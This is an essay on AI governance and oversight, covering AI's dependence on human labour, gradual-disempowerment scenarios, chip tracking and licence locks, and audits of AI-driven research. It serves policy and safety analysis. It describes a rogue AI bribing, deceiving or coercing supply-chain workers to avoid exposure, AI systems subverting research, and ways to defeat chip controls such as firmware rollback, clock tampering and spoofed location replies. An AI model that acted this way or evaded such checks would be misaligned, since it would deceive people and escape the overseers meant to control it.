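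A milestone short of full self-sufficiency may matter more. Cotra asks how many people AI would still need if it directed all their work through cameras and earpieces. She thinks thousands is plausible, alongside millions of robots. Lee tentatively guesses tens of millions, because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If an essential ore comes from one mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there. He agrees that such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. Nobody has counted them, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number.

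In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she suggests measuring AI's progress in any industry by asking how much output would fall if all the people left. In every major industry the answer has always been 100%. An industry reaches *adequacy* when the answer first drops below 100%, so that machines can keep it running by themselves, however poorly. At *parity*, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and at *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. She thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy. The production of AI, from mines to power plants, would get there later.

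Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about whether AI's rapid progress in software will carry over to machines that handle objects. Robotics has a long record of missed dates, which favours Lee's longer forecast. But much of that record comes from years when the software was far worse, and forecasters have recently underestimated AI. Lee says he would shorten his forecast if the number of humanoids grew quickly, even if they weren't very good. Cotra says she would lengthen hers if general-purpose robotics made no progress for two or three years or if automation stopped spreading through the supply chain.

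### How competition could remove people

Companies could take people out of the supply chain without any AI rebelling. AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, tech companies sell software that helps managers run their firms more profitably. It works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities can negotiate faster than anyone else, so they increasingly trade with one another. With robotic factories, they become what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without input from any company outside it.

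Nobody in the story is attacked or even treated badly. The workers retire on very generous terms, and goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove harm in court. People eventually realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, but by then they rely on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch tells the story several ways. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all, so correcting or shutting down a single AI system or company wouldn't prevent that ending.

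The story doesn't explain why a company's AI, which is supposed to work for its owners, wouldn't pay them their profits and warn them that the water was running out. The best explanation is that boards give up checking. Each board finds that checking its AI's decisions slows the company down, so it tells the AI to carry on without asking, while wishing that every other board would slow down too. That is believable for routine decisions, but it is less believable that thousands of boards would all keep quiet while their members ran short of drinking water.

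Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea from companies to governments and culture. They point out that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't work without people's labour. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security forces, elections might continue, but the government would lose a practical reason to care about the result. They compare this to states that live off oil and gas and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

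The process can start before AI can do the work well. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which leaves fewer skilled people and a stronger case for using AI. In their mild version, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the severe version, people can no longer afford food or land, because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably.

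Many people would notice this and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and leave out protest, political backlash and open conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that companies made rich by AI could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is still a strong reason to doubt a smooth, unopposed slide. It isn't especially comforting, because he expects major social conflict, some of it caused by people merely anticipating very powerful AI.

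Robots that build robots could speed all this up. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, argues that once AI and robots can do all the work of making more robots, each generation enlarges the workforce that builds the next. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this "industrial explosion" into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss whether the physical economy could double every week, and how much natural resources would limit that growth. The first phase is Lee's earpiece economy, which requires much less of robots than the later phases do.

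Robot production today is a long way from this. Denain and Rivière, who assume that ordinary people run the factories, calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take 40,000 construction workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000 people. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

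Humanoids may also be the wrong thing to monitor. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that machines can make more machines without "hordes of robots building more robots". A factory with no people in it might also have no humanoids, so a limit on the number of humanoids would not cover it.

### Ways to keep people in the chain

If self-sufficiency depends on deployment, as in Cotra's definition, people could hold it off by leaving some essential steps unautomated, even after AI became able to do them. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in certain fields and limit AI ownership of assets. They also propose taxing AI-generated revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important industries. These proposals are only a few lines long and don't specify which jobs in a chip plant or power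 station people should keep.

One option is **human approval for new capacity**, which would require an official to approve each new mine, chip plant or power station before machines could build it. Most countries already require permits for such projects, so this review could be added to an existing process. Licences for the chips themselves are a separate control. The review would slow growth more when industry was growing faster. If the number of robots doubled every year, a one-month review before each doubling would leave about 600 times as many robots after ten years, instead of about 1,000 times as many. If the number doubled every week, the same review would make each doubling take about five times as long. Companies would therefore have the strongest motive to avoid the review when growth was fastest, which is also when the review would matter most.

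A stricter rule would set **limits on robot-built robot factories**. People could run the only plants that made some essential part, so that robots could never make more robots by themselves. Lithography machines would be a better choice for that part than precision reducers, an obvious candidate today, because they are much harder to copy. Reducers are fairly easy to make, and Denain and Rivière expect Chinese suppliers to expand quickly. Nobody seems to have published a detailed version of this idea, and it would be expensive for any country that adopted it alone. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could use robot-built factories to outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in trying.

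**Manual fallback** has clearer support. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for handing it back to them. They ask whether people could take a job back in practice, since a legal right to do so is worth little if nobody remembers how. The owners of power grids and hospitals would pay for the spare equipment and drills, and would pass the cost on to customers. Manual fallback reduces people's dependence on AI but doesn't keep AI dependent on people, so it works best alongside a measure that does.

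The most direct measure is to reserve **maintenance roles for people**. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a critique of replacing workers with AI, comes close to proposing this. It suggests official scrutiny of large job cuts linked to AI, deep cuts to training, and greater reliance on outside AI platforms. It also acknowledges that some firms would game a threshold, for example by announcing 499 redundancies if scrutiny began at 500.

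Reserving jobs for people might be cheap in a chip plant. If TSMC's 3,000 people in Arizona cost an assumed $150,000 each, the total would be $450 million a year, on a site that costs tens of billions of dollars to build. Lee doubts that an empty plant would save much, which also suggests that keeping people there wouldn't cost much. The drawbacks would be greater where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. If a law kept miners underground after robots could replace them, some would die, which is hard to justify as insurance against AI.

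Kulveit and colleagues call limits on AI influence stopgaps and don't expect them to last. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it, and if only some countries adopt it, the strongest economies may end up where people have the least influence. That seems right for a general ban on automation. A rule that covered only a few essential, low-cost jobs might last longer, because a company would gain less by breaking it.

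### When dependence gives people leverage

In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed the ports on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years, and their new contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Importers and their customers bore the cost. The dockworkers were a tiny share of the American workforce, but they all knew what they were stopping, they belonged to one union, and nobody else could unload the ships.

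Few of the people who sustain AI are in that position. Miners, electricians and chip engineers work for different employers in different countries, and most don't know which AI system their work supports. This makes them easier to bribe, deceive or threaten one at a time.

The more people a rogue AI needs, the harder it is for it to rely on threats and bribes. Suppose it needed n people who knew what they were serving, and each had a 0.1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stayed secret would be 0.999^n, which is 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. This is why Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, when a small number of coerced or willing people could be enough. AI Impacts similarly argues that controlling everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading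 a chosen few. Neither argument applies if the workers don't know what they are serving.

People also depend on AI. In one version of Critch's story, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments would have to fight a civil war against everyone who relies on it. In such a contest, the people who control the electricity could act fastest, and the side that can hold out longer wins. A data centre that lost its technicians would decline over months, but a hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without AI would be in trouble the same day.

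All of this assumes an AI that plans ahead. AI Impacts accepts that a system without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, though it would have less reason to seize power. The technicians' ability to walk out would not deter such a system, but they might still be able to stop it by cutting its power.

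## What control do chips and data centres give?

The companies that make AI chips have the same kind of leverage as the dockworkers, because they are few and nobody can replace them. Governments can work through these companies to influence what everyone else does with AI, an approach called *compute governance*. Compute is the easiest part of the supply chain to govern because chips are physical objects with serial numbers and only a few companies can make good ones, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set.

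Nvidia designs the chips behind about 60% of the world's AI compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate from early 2026. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest, and all four rely mainly on TSMC to make them. TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in late 2025, according to the market researcher TrendForce. ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory. Most of the finished chips go into very large data centres, the biggest of which draw around a gigawatt, as much as 800,000 American homes. Their size and power use make them hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

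This gives a lot of leverage to the governments that can restrict these companies' exports, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, while most other countries are only customers.

### From the factory to the running program

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI, lists the measures that governments would need for a halt and grades how ready the technology is for each. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means the technology needs significant work, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

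The natural starting point is a record of where every chip goes. Manufacturers and distributors would report past sales as well as new ones, which needs no new technology, so the grade is high. Barnett and colleagues want governments to begin soon because tracking gets harder with delay. But new chips quickly outnumber old ones. The paper cites a forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, chips sold before tracking began would provide a tenth of the total after two years and a hundredth after four, though even a hundredth of the world's AI compute is a lot.

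A sales record shows only where a chip went first. To find out where it is now, a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. A chip that replies after t milliseconds is therefore at most

d = 150 × t km

away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, couldn't reply in less than 25. A smuggler can slow the reply down but can't speed it up, so tampering only widens the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious in itself, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* quotes an engineer's view that the method can locate a chip to within a country. It would be less reliable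 near a border.

The reply also has to come from the right chip. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to reply while the chip ran somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues grade location tracking built into the hardware as low. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory tracking, counters that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Both could be right, because a prototype can work for an honest owner and still fail against one who physically tampers with the chip.

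Inspectors can check the location reports by visiting. They don't need to count every chip. If an operator has removed a fraction m of the chips, the chance that a random check of k serial numbers finds at least one missing is

P = 1 − (1 − m)^k.

If 1% of a site's chips were missing, 300 random checks would reveal the gap about 95% of the time, whether the site should hold 20,000 chips or 200,000. An operator with a week's warning could borrow chips from another site, so some inspections have to be unannounced. Barnett and colleagues grade inspections as high, along with permanent monitoring by resident inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras. They grade moving the world's AI chips into a small number of registered data centres as medium. This move would make both inspections and monitoring easier.

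A regulator can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing, so the paper includes limits on what chips may run, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model. One way to enforce a cap is to restrict the connections between chips. Slow connections would hold back training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, but would barely affect a finished model, which needs only a few chips to answer questions. Another way is to build chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently, an option the paper grades as medium.

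Governments would also have to monitor how data centres are used. They could measure a data centre's activity from outside and try to infer whether it is training a model or serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes this harder. The model practises tasks and developers reward good results, so it spends much of its training generating answers, as it does for customers. Software could inspect the programs directly, but Barnett and colleagues give this method a low grade and warn that it may be easier to subvert than others. They also propose auditors inside the companies, protection for whistleblowers and espionage.

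A government could use the crude measures on this list today, such as counting chips or switching off a whole building, but most of the precise ones aren't ready. It could not, for example, reliably allow cancer research on a chip while blocking the training of a dangerous model on the same chip. A halt in 2026 would therefore sacrifice more of AI's benefits than a halt after a few years' work on the hardware.

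### An operating licence on the chip

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a more precise tool in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). An AI chip would work only while it held a valid operating licence. In a typical design, the manufacturer or a regulator issues a digitally signed file that identifies the chip and sets an expiry date or a limit on computation. A secure module on the chip checks the signature. Owners who follow the rules get a new file before the old one runs out.

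When a licence lapses, the chip stops doing AI work, or slows down in milder versions of the scheme, until it receives a new licence. Nobody has to find the chip or get into the building. CNAS suggested starting with updates to the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a regulator can shut chips down. With 30-day licences, chips would keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator stopped renewing them, or 15 days on average if the expiry dates were evenly spread. That is fast enough to enforce an export rule but too slow to stop an AI agent that is already copying itself. One-day licences would work faster, but then a day's fault at the licensing office could shut down the chips that hospitals and banks rely on.

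Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. An owner might reinstall old firmware that lacks the check, set back the chip's clock, or disturb its voltage at the right moment so that it skips the check. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip. CNAS says the necessary defences depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. A cloud company that might cheat if nobody would notice is much easier to defend against than a government that has seized the chips and has years to take them apart.

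*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem. One proposal is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for authorisation, so that an attacker has to defeat many of them. *Interim Report* (2024), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed a more flexible mechanism on the chip that could enforce rules agreed later. Several of Barnett and colleagues' measures rely on this mechanism, which is one reason those measures get a low grade.

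Nvidia objected in an August 2025 blog post that a kill switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers. This is a serious objection to a badly designed operating licence. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them, and a researcher soon found a flaw in it. A CNAS (2024) report gives a more encouraging example, the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run and helps deter theft. But Apple's module mostly protects the owner from other people, whereas an operating licence has to work against the owner, who has the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it.

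### Where American law stands

Congress is close to requiring chip tracking, but not to requiring that chips have a licence to start up. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, kept mainly the tracking. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, a draft excluded consumer hardware, did not suggest compulsory kill switches and left measures such as slowing chips down for later study.

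The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already offers customers an optional location service, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

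In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes tracking requirements. The House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

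The tracking may arrive slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, describes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require some security mechanism on exported chips. The department also has two years from enactment to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month on those terms, the better mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030, more than two years after the METR trend reaches year-long software tasks.

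Rehman also notes that inspections are optional and need only be "periodic", which gives smugglers time to prepare, and that the department may keep a central record of exported chips but doesn't have to. That record would be cheap, and a future treaty could use it. Negotiators may have changed these terms since March, but the aim in any version is to keep chips out of China, and a system designed for that won't track chips that stay in American data centres.

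### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

Also on 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). He allegedly acted for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and the charges are unproven. The alleged diversion was worth $2.5 billion, according to Verilumia's *U.S. indictment alleges $2.5 billion Nvidia diversion to China* (2026). At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 60,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

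*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed the following month. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. When two congressional committees questioned him this month, he no longer denied that smuggling had occurred, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Regular checks on the chips' location would probably have raised the alarm earlier, because a seller's records show only the first buyer.

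Location checks don't stop a company in China from renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips never leave Malaysia. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Enforcing that would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers really are.

China also makes its own AI chips, designed by Huawei and produced by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. They are made in smaller numbers than Nvidia's best chips and perform worse. The United States can't require Huawei to put a licence module in its chips, and every restriction on Nvidia gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei. Limits on chipmaking equipment slow Chinese production but don't prevent it. As Axios notes, CNAS's plan requires countries to coordinate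 so that all cutting-edge chips have the mechanism. In practice, that means an agreement with China. Acting alone, the United States can use chips to stay ahead of China, but not to halt AI development everywhere.

### Training needs a large site, but running a model doesn't

The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 could run more than a thousand copies of the finished model at once, because each copy needs only 8 or 16 chips. A rule aimed at training sites would not cover the smaller sites that can run the model. Meta also published the weights, so anyone with a single well-equipped server can run it.

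Barnett and colleagues write that if dangerous models already exist, governments have to concentrate on restricting what people run, and rules about training matter less. They suggest limiting the release of weights, which they grade high because it needs no invention, though it comes too late for weights already published. They also suggest models that work only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would be hard to use, but they give low grades to this and to monitoring home computers.

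Compute governance is therefore much more effective against models that have not yet been trained than against those that already exist. It is also more effective against a model that needs thousands of copies to do damage than against one that needs a single copy.

### A fixed cap gets weaker every year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls threefold a year. If it starts at C₀, then after t years it is

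C(t) = C₀ / 3^t.

Now suppose a government learns that the capability takes 16,200 chips running for three months, and forbids any training run that large.

| Years after the cap | Share of the original compute needed | Chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16,200 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 600 |
| 4 | 1/81 | 200 |

After four years, the cap is 81 times too high. A developer could legally use 200 chips to reach the capability the cap was meant to prevent. Those chips would fit in 25 servers and draw about 300 kilowatts, so the satellites and electricity companies that could find the original site would be little help in finding them.

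The threefold rate roughly matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over four years, that range means the compute needed would fall by a factor of 11 to almost 800, so a regulator couldn't simply write the right schedule into law in advance.

Regulators could measure algorithmic progress and keep lowering the cap, but eventually it would cover ordinary computers. A cap of 10^26 operations that fell threefold a year would be about 1.7 × 10^21 after ten years, which is roughly what one gaming card can do in a year. The trend may not last that long, and some of the gains appear only in large training runs. Still, this problem explains why a paper about chips also proposes banning some research on algorithms and keeping track of leading researchers. Those measures are much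 more intrusive than counting chips, and harder to enforce, since an important algorithm can be a few lines of code.

It is more realistic to treat compute limits as a way of buying time. If a law-abiding laboratory has R times as much compute as a smuggler, the smuggler reaches the same capability later by about

delay = ln(R) / ln(3) years.

With one hundredth of the compute, the delay is a little over four years. That could be enough time to build better safeguards or finish negotiating a treaty, if people use it to do so.

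Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would avoid many of the problems of monitoring because chip plants are large, expensive and fragile, and rivals could easily check that they had stopped. They think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without limits on research. That is hard to believe if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Even if 10% of existing chips failed every year, the survivors would be able to do 53 times as much after four years as the whole stock could at the start. The delay could last for decades only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply once chips became scarce. It might, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, but nobody has tried such a moratorium.

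## Can people stay in charge of AI design when AI does much of the research?

Better algorithms make a compute cap less effective over time, and AI systems now do much of the research to find them. If nobody at AI companies still followed that research, people would lose control over how those companies design the next model, even if governments counted every chip in the world.

### What AI does and what people still do

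AI research involves writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next and approving the huge training runs that produce new models. AI is taking over these tasks at very different speeds.

Automation of AI research has gone furthest in writing code. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which draws on internal company data, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In March, the median guess among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat high.

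AI is also very good at running experiments when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

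Choosing the next step is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn in a share q of such moments, Claude's suggestion is better in

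0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of them, which is more than half only if q is above 68%. Researchers who go wrong less often than that are still the better guides overall, at least if Claude is a fair judge of itself.

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at picking the important problems, judging whether to trust a result and noticing when an approach won't work. But people can't properly judge a result they haven't looked at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's model to read what another copy has written.

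In August, Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development work as led by Claude, meaning that the model does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the output.

People still approve the big training runs. METR studied Anthropic this autumn and found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's researchers did report "signs of life".

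### Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

Davidson breaks the loop of recursive self-improvement into three steps. A more capable model does more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort makes the next model more capable. Progress keeps accelerating only if every step is strong enough.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis.

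Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. New ideas need testing, and tests need chips, so a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. In the model he uses,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI quadrupled the labour and the compute stayed the same, progress would be 2.1 times as fast. If the company quadrupled its research compute as well, progress would be 4 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but research compute is a different use of chips. If Tadepalli is right, that would help anyone who wants to limit the loop, because chips are much easier to count than ideas.

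OpenAI offered another kind of evidence in November, when it published its *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ),

where N is the number of pieces of text and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure as if it had four equally likely continuations to choose from.

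*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI calculates loss with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

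The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's models are improving faster, but only weak evidence that AI is the cause. Ordinary human research could also explain the jump. The pseudonymous gw writes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president gave a similar account of the model released around the kink in the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

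The data may be more useful for setting limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a measure that companies could share. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, companies can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be. The end of pretraining would therefore be a natural point for people to stop and decide whether to continue.

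Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and he agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He doubts that a limit on loss is enough, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A company that had reached its loss limit could keep improving its models with reinforcement learning, or use the wait to invent better training methods.

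### Why the metrics don't set a limit

A limit on loss also leaves open what "well enough" means. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, try to make the question measurable. They define

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved,

and propose metrics for each part. Some track how far automation has gone, such as the number of researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how much of its budget goes to chips rather than staff. Others track oversight more directly. A company would record which high-stakes decisions it lets AI make, what its AI systems have permission to do, and how often one subverts the research. It would also look back at serious defects to see which ones its reviewers missed. Governments could collect the sensitive figures confidentially and publish only industry totals.

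This would be much better than guessing, but Chan and colleagues explain why a high level of automation could be good or bad for oversight. An AI that writes all the code might give researchers more time to check it, and it leaves much fuller logs than a human programmer does. But the researchers might lose the close knowledge of the code that they need to spot mistakes. If a company reported that AI wrote 95% of its code, nobody could tell from that number which of these had happened.

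The metrics for oversight come closer, but most of them are only available late, because someone has to find a defect before anyone can ask why the reviewers missed it. They also lack a threshold. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value would indicate too much risk, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named one for the metrics it already publishes. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a survey in which one AI researcher thought that the more concrete a red line became, the less it reflected the danger that worried people.

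Companies and outsiders can also disagree about whether a safety threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

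### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research, instead of counting what the AI does. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to an independent examiner. If they can't, work that depends on that research stops.

The audit covers one *contribution*, which might be an experiment and its conclusions, a new data set or a change to the training recipe. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents did it. For any question about the design, the software's behaviour or the reasons for the team's decisions, at least one member must be able to give a proper answer. The team needs only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain the trained model's behaviour beyond what the industry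 already understands.

The auditors should be outsiders with the same expertise as the people they examine. They work inside the company for months, with access to its code and documents, and prepare without telling the team. Then, at short notice, they call a meeting of about 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defence. The team may use software, including AI, to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or to compose answers.

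One of the paper's two fictional cases shows the purpose of the questions. A team has built a system that tries out many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of it, people reviewed every change, and all the usual indicators look healthy. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a trial that stops early, the leader replies that the system leaves it out. In fact, the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the other trials, so an unfinished version could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

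After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the restriction ends only when the auditors have confirmed that the team now understands its work. If failures recur or involve critical systems, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw what it has already released. A team that keeps postponing the meeting faces the same restrictions until it attends. It can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals aren't supposed to be penalized, since fear for their jobs would give them a reason to bluff.

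The auditors can examine only a sample, so the formula for random chip inspections applies here too. The last column below assumes that auditors pass half of the teams that should fail.

| Contributions that should fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | If auditors miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |

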